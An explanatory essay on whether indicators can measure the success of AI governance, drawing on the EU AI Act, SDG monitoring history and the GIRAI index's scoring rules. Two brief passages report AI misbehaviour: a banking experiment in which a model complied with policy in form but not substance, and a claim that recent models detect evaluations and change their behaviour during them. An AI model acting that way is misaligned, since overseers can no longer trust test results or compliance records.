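# Can development indicators measure the success of AI governance?

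## What would success in AI governance mean, and what can an indicator show?

AI governance is the effort to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. An AI governance institution is any law, regulator, testing institute, international body or binding company policy that serves this purpose. Most of these institutions are only a few years old. Governments and researchers have begun to score them using indicators, which are figures that represent the state of something and can be tracked over time. Statisticians score countries on poverty, health and schooling in much the same way. Whether indicators can show success depends on the institutions' goals, which differ considerably.

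### What the institutions are for

The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, restates the Act's aims in its preamble. They are a working single market, wider use of "human-centric and trustworthy AI", strong protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The Act could do well on one aim and badly on another. For example, European firms could double their use of AI in a year while the number of people harmed by it also doubled.

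The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, and the amendment extends the ban to systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. "High-risk" systems, such as software that sifts job applicants, stay legal but are subject to heavy duties. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the main group of these systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

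A national testing institute has a narrower job. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests the most capable models, sometimes before release, so that the government learns early of dangerous abilities. Under company safety frameworks, the developers of these models commit to testing their own systems and to adding safeguards, or withholding a model, once it crosses a stated threshold. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six governance arrangements and judged the voluntary commitments of AI companies to be the weakest design, but included them because they are the governance that actually operates for the most capable AI systems.

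The United Nations has added two bodies that do not make rules. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations describes its task as helping governments make major decisions about AI when the evidence is uncertain and conflicting. In its first report, in July 2026, the Panel warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with the technology, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Days later, it presented the report in Geneva to the second body, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments and others together to discuss cooperation (United Nations, 2026). The Panel would succeed if it led to better-informed decisions, and the Dialogue if it led to more cooperation, but both outcomes are far removed from any particular person's injury or loss.

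### Frequent harms and catastrophic risk

Some of the harms that these institutions try to prevent are frequent, affecting many people individually every year. Criminals defraud people with cloned voices, employers turn away good applicants on the advice of biased software, and products with faulty AI components hurt their users. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass casualties or lasting damage to civilisation, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help.

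The AI Act's definition of risk covers both frequent harms and rare catastrophes, because it combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as the German regulator's guidance explains (Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*). If one simply multiplies the two, a product fault that kills ten people every year has the same expected toll as an accident that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million. Statisticians could count the deaths from the faulty product and see the number fall after a recall. But they would count no deaths from the accident in almost every year, whether or not the law reduced the risk.

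How far the methods of development statistics apply to AI governance depends on that difference. A regulator of hiring software could in principle cite its record as evidence of success, but the UK institute and the company frameworks exist largely to prevent things that have not happened.

### The results chain

Development agencies had to decide what to measure long before AI regulators did. Their standard tool is the results chain, which divides the path from spending money to improving lives into steps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, set out the vocabulary in 2002 and revised it in its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). Governments now use the results chain well beyond foreign aid.

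A rule on AI in hiring is one example. Under draft European guidelines, a recruitment tool may count as high-risk if it materially influences the hiring decision, even if a person makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The delay to December 2027 also applies to these tools, so the later steps in the table are hoped for and have not yet been observed.

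| Step | Meaning | A rule on AI in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff and equipment | The regulator's budget and inspectors |
| Activities | Work that turns inputs into outputs | Inspections of hiring software |
| Outputs | The products and services that result | Published audits; orders to correct a tool |
| Outcomes | Short- and medium-term effects of the outputs | Fewer qualified applicants wrongly rejected |
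| Impacts | Wider and longer-term effects, intended or not | Fairer access to work; perhaps some employers giving up such software |

Progress from one row to the next is not guaranteed, because it depends on conditions that the OECD calls assumptions. A bigger budget yields more inspections only if the regulator can recruit people who understand the software. Published audits reduce wrongful rejections only if auditors pick the tools that cause them, their tests detect the problem, and employers repair those tools rather than replace them with others that are just as bad.

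According to the OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results*, organisations fully control their inputs, activities and outputs but only partly control outcomes. An agency can therefore report most confidently on the upper rows, which matter least to the public.

INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide from a British charity that trains aid organisations, warns that agencies do not define or apply these three terms consistently. The same problem occurs in AI governance. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026), a scheme that turns UNICEF guidance into checkable requirements, lists both the rate of adverse events and how promptly an organisation resolves complaints as "outcome metrics". The rate of adverse events describes what happens to children, but resolving complaints promptly is something the organisation does,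 so in the OECD's terms it belongs earlier in the results chain.

### Kinds of indicator

An activity indicator measures what institutions have or do, such as laws passed, bodies founded or audits completed. It covers the first three rows of the table. An outcome indicator measures what happens to people or the world, such as injuries, fraud losses or wrongful refusals. According to the OECD's glossary, an indicator is always approximate and needs interpretation even when the figure behind it is accurate.

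Activity in AI governance is easy to count. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 950 governance documents by the risks and sectors they cover. The Geneva Dialogue drew over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. For *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), researchers ran a keyword search over the governance documents of 201 companies, read those of the six with the most matches, and designed sixteen indicators partly on that basis. These figures describe how much people are doing and writing, but they don't measure outcomes.

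A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something nobody measures directly. For example, complaints about hiring software could serve as a proxy for wrongful rejections. But if applicants learn from a new law that they have a right to complain, complaints may rise while wrongful rejections fall. Anyone who takes the proxy at face value will then wrongly conclude that the law made things worse.

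A target is a value of an indicator that someone undertakes to reach by a date, for instance half as many wrongful rejections by 2030. Setting a target gives people a reason to move the number. A composite index is a single score made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. One example is the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI). The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) methodology states that the index does not assess whether governance measures work.

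### Three demands on a measure of success

A measure can show that an institution succeeds only if it captures the right thing, data for it exist, and someone can attribute a change in it to the institution.

Measuring the right thing is hard because good paperwork and good protection can look alike from outside. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), a study of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, distinguishes between governance activity, governance value and risk reduction. Governance activity consists of policies, committees, dashboards and audit files. Governance value appears when this activity helps an organisation notice a problem, assign responsibility for it and correct it. An organisation can have plenty of governance activity but little governance value or risk reduction.

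*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers gave a single language model 300 invented banking cases and a written policy to follow. When the policy existed only as text in the model's instructions, 27 per cent of its deferrals were vacuous, complying in form but not in substance. The figure fell to about 7 per cent once the researchers enforced the rules mechanically. Because the cases were invented and the model, Llama 3.1 70B, is old, the percentages are weak evidence about real banks. The result does show that a record can satisfy a rule's wording but miss its purpose, and that a suitable measure can detect the difference.

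Some fields have far more of the necessary data than others, as two cases in Rost's comparison show. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised over 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, records device injuries in a database of adverse events. Many American courts use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but no body monitors these tools across the states, and what the public knows about their errors comes largely from outsiders. Journalists at ProPublica found that one such tool, COMPAS, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants. That finding measures an outcome, but a single investigation cannot show whether the tool's results have improved since.

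The AI Act should eventually yield some data. Providers will need a system for reporting serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights, according to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Incident reports are poorly suited to counting wrongful rejections of job applicants, because applicants seldom know that software played a part, and identifying the wrongful cases means deciding who was qualified. Evaluators also need a baseline, a record of conditions before the rule applied. The delay to December 2027 leaves about a year to collect one for hiring.

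Measuring success also requires attribution, which the OECD's glossary defines as ascribing a causal link between observed changes and a specific intervention. The intervention need not be the only cause, but evaluators have to allow for the others. Suppose wrongful rejections fall by a fifth in the two years after the hiring rule starts. Software vendors may have released better products in the meantime, or a labour shortage may have made employers less choosy. The rule's effect is the difference between the observed change and the counterfactual, meaning the change that would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance by difference-in-differences, which compares the change where a rule applied with the change where it did not.

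These demands conflict. A regulator can take credit for the audits it publishes, since nobody else publishes them, and it already has the data. Wrongful rejections matter far more, but they are not recorded, and they have many causes, so a change in their number is hard to attribute to the regulator.

### Three positions

People who think outcomes are measurable tend to see the shortage of data as a choice. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Ramos, 2026) makes this argument about governments' own use of AI. Public debate focuses on how much AI agencies use and how risky it is, but Ramos thinks it is more useful to ask whether AI measurably improves people's dealings with government. One candidate measure already exists, the value of unclaimed federal benefits. Eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion a year, partly because the paperwork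 is too hard. On this view, regulators could track wrongful rejections or fraud losses in the same way if someone paid for surveys, audits and incident reporting. The medical device database supports this view. More funding would help less with attribution, since unclaimed benefits would rise and fall for many reasons besides AI, and it cannot produce a yearly count of catastrophes.

Others would settle for activity measures, because institutions control their activities, the figures are available now, and good rules ought to lead to good results. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) makes the most careful case for that last step. It proposes scoring an AI system's outputs on how well they match an institution's policy and, separately, on how well the evidence supports them. The paper argues that conformity with policy should track outcomes because policies distil best practice, but concedes that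 this can fail where a policy is out of date. That is a serious exception in AI, where policies can date quickly. The European Union had to amend its list of banned practices within two years, after image generators made a new kind of abuse easy. The two scores also diverged in 51 per cent of the outputs tested, so it is hard to see how both could closely track good results.

The remaining position is that such measurement misleads. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that AI oversight rests on measurements that the AI industry shapes. Developers optimise their models for the benchmarks, so the models score well on tests without becoming safer in use. The three call measurement potentially valuable but want regulators to govern through continuing inquiry. Their argument is about tests of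 AI models and applies less to rankings of governments, because ministries adapt to rankings more slowly than developers adapt models to benchmarks. It is stronger for catastrophic risk, where test results are among the few numbers available and, as Rost notes, recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it.

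## What do the Sustainable Development Goal indicators measure, and what do they miss?

Ten years of tracking the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) can inform efforts to score AI governance with indicators. In 2015, all 193 United Nations member states adopted the goals, which are promises on poverty, health, climate, justice and much else, most of them due by 2030. Statisticians then had to find a way to track every promise. UN agencies are now reviewing their digital indicators, and some participants want to add AI governance.

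### Goals, targets and indicators

The SDGs consist of goals, targets and indicators. The 17 goals are broad aims, such as healthy lives for all. They divide into 169 more specific targets, each with at least one indicator. Under target 3.1, for example, governments committed to cutting the global maternal mortality ratio to below 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030, and the first indicator is that ratio. The United Nations' *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* gives the full wording. The indicator list has 251 entries but only 234 different indicators, because thirteen appear under two or three targets, as the UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* page explains.

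Some of the indicators measure outcomes and others measure activity. Target 1.5, on protecting poor people from disasters, has both kinds. Statisticians count the people who die or go missing in disasters and the countries that have adopted a national disaster strategy, so readers can at least notice if more countries adopt strategies but deaths do not fall. Target 12.6, on sustainable business, has only an activity indicator, the number of companies publishing sustainability reports, which can rise even if those companies pollute as much as before.

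In March 2015 the UN Statistical Commission, where national chief statisticians meet, set up the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs) to choose the indicators. Its members currently come from the national statistical offices of 27 countries, and international organisations attend as observers. Those organisations do much of the later work as "custodian agencies". A custodian develops the method for an indicator, collects figures from countries, checks estimates with them and computes the regional and global totals.

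The expert group also sorts the indicators into three tiers by readiness. A Tier I indicator has an internationally agreed method, and countries regularly produce data that cover at least half the countries and half the population in every region where the indicator is relevant. A Tier II indicator has an agreed method, but countries do not regularly produce the data. A Tier III indicator has no agreed method yet.

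| Grade | At adoption | December 2019 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I | 83 | 116 | 165 |
| Tier II | 59 | 92 | 61 |
| Tier III | 83 | 20 | 0 |
| Mixed (parts in different tiers) | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The first column comes from IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review that the expert group prepared for the Statistical Commission's March meeting. The other two columns come from the UN Statistical Commission's *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group* (2025) and the UN Statistics Division's *Tier classification* (2026).

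### One indicator from start to finish

Under target 17.8, governments promised to get a technology bank and a science capacity-building scheme for the least developed countries fully working by 2017, and to increase the use of technology, "in particular information and communications technology" (quoted on the *Indicator 17.8.1* page of Malta's National Statistics Office). The only indicator for this target is the proportion of individuals using the internet, which relates to technology use but doesn't measure whether the bank or the scheme is working.

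National statistical offices measure internet use by asking a sample of people whether they have been online at least once in the past three months. The indicator's custodian is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, which gathers the national results and computes regional ones by dividing the total number of users by the total population. If a region consists of a country of 10 million people with 90 per cent online and a country of 90 million with 30 per cent online, the regional figure is (9 + 27) ÷ 100, or 36 per cent, whereas a plain average of the two countries would be 60 per cent. National and global figures can still be inconsistent because some countries use their own definition of an internet user or survey a different age range, according to the World Bank's *Indicator* page on this measure.

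The once-in-three-months rule was criticised in July 2026 at a Geneva session on digital indicators organised by the European University Institute, a research university in Florence. The organisers' summary, *Data & Indicator Lab* (2026), describes how the rule hides the gap between people who are always online and people who barely are, and lets states hide inequality behind access figures. For example, two countries could both report 80 per cent, although nearly all users in the first have a connection at home and half of those in the second borrow a relative's phone every couple of months to receive a payment. The second government could truthfully say it had caught up with the first, despite this difference in access.

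There is still a decent case for the rule. People can answer a yes-or-no question reliably, it costs little to add to a survey, and a hundred countries can ask it in the same way. If statisticians switched to measuring daily use, they would get a more informative number, but nobody could compare it with the last ten years of data. Most arguments about indicators for AI will run into the same trade-off between informative numbers and comparable ones.

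### What the list contains on AI

None of the 234 indicators mentions artificial intelligence. This is unsurprising because the targets date from 2015, but statisticians could have added an indicator in the full reviews of 2020 and 2025. In the 2025 review, the expert group kept the overall size of the list fixed, refused proposals without an agreed method and required enough global data from the start, as its members describe in their review. An indicator of harm from AI would have been refused for lacking an agreed method and enough global data, and probably also because of the limit on the list's size.

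Several existing indicators come near the subject.

| Indicator | What it measures | What AI could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5.1 | Research and development spending as a share of GDP | Push it up as firms spend more on AI research, whether careful or reckless |
| 9.b.1 | Medium and high-tech industry's share of value added | Push it up in countries that make chips and servers |
| 17.6.1 | Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people | Very little directly |
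| 10.3.1, repeated as 16.b.1 | Share of people who say they felt discriminated against or harassed in the past year | Push it up if biased software turns people away and they notice |
| 3.6.1 | Death rate from road traffic injuries | Add deaths in crashes of self-driving cars, and remove any that such cars prevent |
| 8.8.1 | Injuries at work per 100,000 workers | Add injuries from AI-controlled machines |

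The Goal 9 indicators measure technological capacity. A country could improve on all of them by building a large AI industry without passing any laws about it. Goal 17 is mostly about access to technology and international cooperation, and its most relevant indicators measure broadband and internet use.

The discrimination indicator is more promising, since it measures an outcome and appears under both the inequality goal (Goal 10) and the goal on peace, justice and institutions (Goal 16). If a rule on hiring software worked, fewer people would suffer discrimination, but the indicator might not show the change. Suppose 12 per cent of a country's adults report discrimination, and biased hiring software accounts for one adult in 200, or half a percentage point. A rule that eliminated this bias would lower the figure to 11.5 per cent. But in a survey of 5,000 people, sampling error alone can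 move the result by about 0.9 points in either direction, so the survey could not reliably detect the improvement. The calculation also assumes that victims know they were discriminated against, and rejected job applicants often don't.

Road deaths and workplace injuries have the same dilution problem. Many countries record them well, but AI currently causes so few of them that the totals are almost useless for judging whether AI rules work. Someone would need to record whether an AI system was involved in each case.

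### What ten years of figures show

In 2026 the UN had enough trend data to assess 139 of the 169 targets, leaving 30 whose progress is unknown. According to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era*, 15 per cent of the 139 (about 21 targets) were on track and 21 per cent showed moderate progress. Another 49 per cent were advancing only marginally or not at all, and 15 per cent (about 21 targets) had fallen below their 2015 levels. The indicators measure changes since 2015, but they can't show on their own whether the goals caused any of those changes.

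In the UN's statistics on country coverage, a country has trend data if it has at least two data points since 2015. Two points are too few to distinguish a lasting change from one unusual year.

Data coverage varies widely by subject. Health, water and energy are well covered, with trend data exceeding 80 per cent in some areas. Coverage remains below a third for gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice. The expert group's review attributes the gaps to missing surveys, legal obstacles, low priority and the sensitivity of some topics. Indicator 5.2.2, on sexual violence against women by someone other than a partner, has been on the list since the beginning. In October 2025 the global database still held no figures for it, though the statisticians expected some by December.

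This is a bad sign for AI governance, which has far more in common with peace and justice than with water supply. An inspector can test whether a village has clean water, but measuring whether people have equal access to justice, or whether an automated decision treated them fairly, depends on contested definitions. The government collecting the figures may also be embarrassed by them.

Supporters of the SDGs also expected more funding for statistics, but most of it never came. One early estimate put the cost of monitoring at $1 billion a year, and another put it at close to $3 billion for 144 low- and middle-income countries. Foreign aid, which pays for much of this work in poor countries, fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. Statistical offices in those countries say the cuts are already affecting household surveys, which any indicator of everyday AI harm would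 probably need. Of the 135 countries with a national statistical plan under way in 2025, only 59 per cent had fully funded it. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 15 per cent had.

### Promises first, measurement later

The expert group's review explains how some of this happened. Its main finding is that diplomats settled the targets separately from the people who would have to measure them. Between 2012 and 2015, statisticians sent the negotiators 29 notes on measurement and a list matching possible indicators to draft targets. They urged the negotiators to make targets numerical and give them deadlines wherever possible. But the statisticians were volunteering this advice, usually at short notice, and the negotiators did not have to follow it.

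The targets were almost final when the expert group first met in June 2015, and governments then ruled out reopening them, to preserve the targets' "political balance". The statisticians had nine months to produce a complete set of indicators, and they received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations. They had hoped for one indicator per target but soon gave up, because many targets contain several promises. Target 8.3, for example, covers job creation, entrepreneurship, creativity, innovation and the growth of small firms, but its only indicator is the share of employment that is informal.

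Another problem is that only about 30 per cent of the 169 targets, or roughly 50, include a number to reach. The target on maternal mortality has one, but Target 10.3, to "ensure equal opportunity and reduce inequalities of outcome", does not. Yet the UN reports progress on 139 targets, so somebody other than the negotiators had to decide what "on track" means for nearly 90 of them, if not more. This is why the UN, the EU's statistical office Eurostat and the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a network of research institutions, can judge the same progress differently.

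Some governments also told their statisticians to oppose indicators they found politically sensitive. Some custodian agencies bypassed the statisticians and lobbied ministries for indicators whose methods the group doubted. According to the review, this pressure was strongest in the early years.

As the previous section explained, a measure of success must capture the right thing, have data and allow attribution. These requirements are hard to meet even when the people writing the goals care about them. For the Sustainable Development Goals, the first two were seriously discussed only after the goals were final, and the third was hardly discussed at all.

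### The critics of indicator-based goals

Some scholars think the approach itself is the problem. In *Eyes on the data* (2024), Koerber, a political scientist at the University of Halle-Wittenberg, calls it "indicator-based goal-setting", in which governments agree on goals without binding rules and rely on published figures to guide policy and embarrass those that fall behind. Koerber looked for disputes in documents from three annual sessions of the Statistical Commission and submissions to the 2020 review, then compared the contested indicators with their targets.

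Koerber sorts the defects in the list of indicators into gaps, mismatches and indicators that change the target. The gaps often favour the powerful. Measures of extreme inequality within countries were dropped during the negotiations, and campaigners later won the inclusion of the Gini coefficient, which is insensitive to changes at the very top and bottom. Mismatches are easy to find. Target 5.b is to use technology to promote women's empowerment, but its indicator is the proportion of people who own a mobile phone, by sex. Target 17.6, on cooperation in science and technology, is measured by broadband subscriptions.

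The third defect is the worst because it can redirect effort. Target 17.17 is to encourage public, public-private and civil society partnerships. Its indicator was originally the money committed to public-private and civil society partnerships. In 2020 the statisticians replaced this with money committed to public-private partnerships for infrastructure, so a partnership with a charity no longer counts. Target 8.9 is on sustainable tourism, but the remaining indicator was tourism's share of GDP, which a resort built over a coral reef would raise. The current list adds the number of people employed in tourism, which covers the part of the target about jobs but not sustainability. Governments would make the same mistake if they promised trustworthy AI and then tracked how many firms had adopted AI.

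Countries also disagree about procedure. China objected to an indicator on women's legal rights to land because experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization rated the laws, and China thought governments should supply the data. Any index in which outsiders grade a country's AI laws is open to the same objection. Some countries have begun to substitute their own indicators, and the Statistical Commission has increasingly accepted this, although it makes countries harder to compare.

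Anyone can confirm the mismatches by comparing a target with its indicator. Koerber's larger claim, that the method contributes to the probable failure of the goals, is harder to establish from documents about disputes. Wars, debt and the pandemic would have slowed progress under any list of indicators. Koerber concedes that the content problems are minor where data are solid, as with poverty, and that countries only sporadically replace the global indicators with their own.

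In 2014 an expert group advising the UN Secretary-General predicted that a "data revolution" would speed up development. A second critique, *Revisiting the assumptions of the data revolution* (Fischer, Cameron and colleagues, 2025), reviews the assumptions behind that prediction, with comments from a network chaired by two people who wrote the group's report. The supply of data grew enormously, but the extra finance for statistics never arrived, the effect on development was inconsistent, and policymakers' ability to use the data did not keep pace. The original group had assumed that policies fail mainly for lack of information, but ministers often had the information and put other priorities first.

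Koerber adds that the effort to collect data displaced other work. Official progress reports gave more space to missing data and the money needed to collect it than to rich countries' failure to meet their aid commitments. An AI regulator could similarly devote more of its reporting each year to why it needs better incident data.

### What the framework built

Defenders of the indicators can point to large improvements in the data. When the framework began, nearly 40 per cent of the indicators had no agreed method, but by 2020 all of them had one. The database grew from 115 indicators in 2016 to 233 in 2026, and from about 330,000 records to 3.2 million. The share of indicators with good country coverage rose from roughly a third to almost 70 per cent. The UN Statistics Division argues that the stronger national statistical systems behind these figures will outlive the goals and be their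 most lasting legacy.

The most relevant point for AI is how quickly the methods were developed. Violence against children and deaths in armed conflict were among the subjects with no accepted international measure in 2015. Custodian agencies and national statisticians agreed on methods in about four years, even though people have strong reasons to hide the facts on these subjects. The objection that nobody yet knows how to measure something is therefore weaker against AI indicators than it sounds. It still has some force, because a conflict death is easier to identify than a wrongful refusal by an algorithm.

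The global commitment to the SDGs also made it politically easier for statistical offices to start collecting figures on corruption, bribery and illicit financial flows, which many governments had preferred not to collect. Some governments still restrict data on inequality and subsidies, though. A global AI indicator might similarly give a statistical office a reason to ask how often the government's own software wrongly stops people's benefits.

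Most of the people making this defence built the framework, so they may be biased. The review's 26 contributors include several former chairs of the expert group. But their conclusion is modest. They want the next set of goals to have fewer targets, a small core of global indicators, more freedom for countries to add their own, and statisticians involved from the first negotiation.

### The review of digital indicators

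Governments have largely repeated the old sequence with AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement with five objectives. The last is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". Governments also agreed in the Compact to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The AI objective has no numerical target or UN indicator, and the question of how to measure it came up later, through a different process.

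That process is the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 and set "action lines", or areas of work, ranging from internet access to media and ethics. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of the summit by adopting resolution 80/173 by consensus, IISD reported. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments asked the UN agencies in charge of the action lines to draw up road maps that link their work to SDG targets and Compact commitments, with possible targets and indicators. They also asked the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development to review all existing digital indicators and methods. Both will report in 2027, when the General Assembly also reviews the Compact.

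The resolution's paragraphs on AI cover training, access to computing power and the two new UN bodies, but include no request for measurement. Its paragraphs on measurement cover connectivity and digital development. So whether AI governance gets an indicator depends largely on how broadly the reviewers interpret their instructions.

The Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, a group of 14 international and regional agencies, maintains a core list of more than 50 digital indicators. The indicators cover networks, use by households and businesses, trade, schools, government and electronic waste. At a 2025 symposium, the Partnership's members presented a first attempt to match the list to the Compact and the summit's action lines. They found indicators missing for employment, health, security, governance and AI, according to the slides in ITU's *Broadening the scope*. The Partnership's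 agenda for a July 2026 session, *Measuring What Matters* (2026), ties the 2027 review to the Compact, which is the best sign so far that the members mean to include AI.

Some official AI statistics already exist. Eurostat asks businesses whether they use AI, what for, how they acquired it and whether they take measures to prevent bias. It also asks households about generative AI. At the same symposium, its representative said that respondents may not know whether they use AI, because so many products now contain it or are marketed as containing it. The representative also said that the technology changes so quickly that questions soon go out of date, and that rewriting them breaks the comparison with earlier years.

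Even if firms answered perfectly, the question about bias would measure only whether they had done something about it. A firm that ran one superficial check would give the same answer as a firm that rebuilt its software. The internet question has a similar limitation, since a single visit in three months makes someone a user.

Participants at the July 2026 session in Geneva, who criticised the internet measure, also described the data as mature for infrastructure but much weaker for rights, the quality of governance and newer subjects such as AI accountability. They noted that many indexes measure what states have committed to and leave out actual risk or practice. They also argued that governments tend to prioritise and fund what they can measure, so a list of indicators dominated by connectivity produces policy with the same emphasis. For rights, AI and cybersecurity, they recommended adding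 indicators of "harm, redress and outcomes" to those that track states' commitments or capacity.

The session lasted 45 minutes and its recommendations are not binding, but the Partnership briefed the participants and invited written proposals. Redress, meaning that a person harmed gets the decision corrected or receives compensation, would be new to the list, and it is harder to measure than it looks. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people a loan, 50 of them complain and 40 win. The regulator can report that 80 per cent of complaints succeeded, but only 4 per cent of the people harmed got redress. Finding that out requires identifying the 950 who never complained, probably through a survey or an audit of the lender's decisions.

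The Partnership also reminded participants that it would judge every proposal on international comparability. Harm and redress are hard to compare across borders, because which refusals count as wrongful depends on each country's law. A country with a weak discrimination law would report fewer wrongful refusals than a country with a strict one, even if its lenders used worse software. Statisticians had a similar problem measuring violence against women and dealt with it by asking people about specific acts, whatever the local law called them. For lending software, they would have to agree on what a fair refusal is before writing the question.

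## What do the existing indices of AI governance measure?

The results of the UN's review of digital indicators will not be published until 2027, but research groups and international organisations already publish scores for AI governance. Most of these indices score countries, and a few score companies. GIRAI is worth examining closely because it has the broadest coverage and its makers publish the scoring rules, so anyone can work out how it scores a law.

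### How GIRAI is built

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, produced the 2026 edition with money mainly from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK foreign ministry. It covers 135 countries and jurisdictions, including Canada and the UK, and governments had no say in which were chosen. A network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators searched local-language sources for public evidence of what each national government had done between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025. They assessed 376 "frameworks" (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), 828 government initiatives and 615 initiatives by civil society organisations such as unions and advocacy groups.

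GIRAI has 38 indicators, 37 of them grouped into three pillars. The AI policy pillar has 17 indicators, each on a topic such as children's rights, human oversight or public procurement, and makes up 60 per cent of a country's score out of 100. Five indicators on civil society engagement make up 10 per cent, and 15 on "enabling conditions", which are general facts about a country, make up 30 per cent. The remaining indicator is a penalty, applied after this weighting, for governments that use AI in unacceptable ways.

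### How a country earns points

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) awards up to 22 points for each of its 17 policy topics, 16 for documents and 6 for initiatives.

| What the researchers look for | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Type of document (a guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1) | 12 |
| The document applies across sectors | 1 |
| The government consulted stakeholders | 1 |
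| The document provides for a responsible body, a plan, a budget and monitoring | 1 |
| The document covers every element of the topic | 1 |
| Government initiatives, at 2 points each | 6 |

Suppose two countries want to stop AI systems from discriminating. The first consults the public and passes a binding law that covers every sector and every element of the topic. The law names an enforcement body, which hasn't started work, and doesn't provide for monitoring results. This country earns 12 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 15.5 points, or 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. The second country publishes a voluntary guideline with equally broad coverage (7 + 1 + 1 = 9 points) and runs three series of workshops (6 points), for a total of 15 points, or 68 on the same scale. The scores are nearly equal although neither country has enforced anything, and both scores would stay the same if discrimination doubled.

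Binding rules score only slightly higher than non-binding ones. In the top category, a binding document earns 12 points and a non-binding one earns 11.

Monitoring counts for even less in the score. A provision for monitoring and evaluation adds half a point in a law but a quarter of a point in a strategy, because there the researchers average it with the other three provisions. A country that wrote monitoring into binding laws on all 17 topics would raise its overall score by at most 1.4 points out of 100 (0.5 ÷ 22 × 60), while running one extra workshop programme on each topic could raise it by up to 5.5 points. A working monitoring system could also count as an initiative, but it would earn the same 2 points as the workshops.

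### Development statistics in the score

The indicators of enabling conditions come from existing international datasets, and none is specific to AI. They cover the rule of law, the affordability of devices for the poorest 40 per cent, the gender gap in mobile internet use, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, cybersecurity, labour rights and peace. Adeleke and colleagues include them because such conditions affect whether rules on AI are feasible and effective. This is reasonable for the rule of law, since a right to challenge an algorithm's decision is hard to enforce without working courts. The argument is weaker for low-carbon electricity, which affects the emissions from data centres but does not show how anyone governs them.

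Because this pillar is worth 30 per cent, a country that came top on all fifteen statistics would score 30 without having done anything about AI. The average score is about 35. A country that moved from the bottom to the top on low-carbon electricity alone would gain 3 points, more than twice what it would gain from having monitoring provisions in every AI law.

Some of these statistics measure outcomes. The peace index, for instance, reflects how safe people are. But those outcomes result from a country's whole history, so an AI law would barely change them, just as a rule on hiring software would barely change the SDG figure for discrimination.

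### The penalty for misuse

The penalty applies when researchers find credible evidence that a government has used an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to human rights or democracy. They sort such cases into seven categories, including biometric surveillance, social scoring, disinformation and the use of AI in armed conflict, and record at most one case per category. One case cuts the final score by 4 per cent, two cases by 7 per cent, three by 9 per cent, and four or more by 10 per cent. A raw score of 50 becomes 48 after one case and 45 after four.

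The penalty is the part of GIRAI that comes closest to measuring harm from AI, but it counts systems rather than the people they affect. A small police pilot and a nationwide surveillance network could each lower a country's score by 4 per cent. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* acknowledges that the penalty may miss the scale and severity of misuse, and that a country that commits serious violations may still score relatively well.

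The count also depends on someone being able to report the misuse. Researchers documented cases in 35 countries, including Canada, the Netherlands and Uruguay, but none in Turkmenistan, which is in the index and is one of the most closed countries in the world. The index's makers acknowledge this bias but defend the indicator because they found cases in a wide variety of countries, so the evidence can be collected. That is true, but a government could still avoid the penalty by silencing the journalists who would have reported the case.

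### What GIRAI found

Of the 135 governments, 128 have made some commitment to responsible AI, yet the average score is about 35 out of 100. Developed economies average 55 and developing ones 27. Researchers treated each topic in each country as one case. Among cases with an active framework, they found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent overall and 45 per cent in developing economies.

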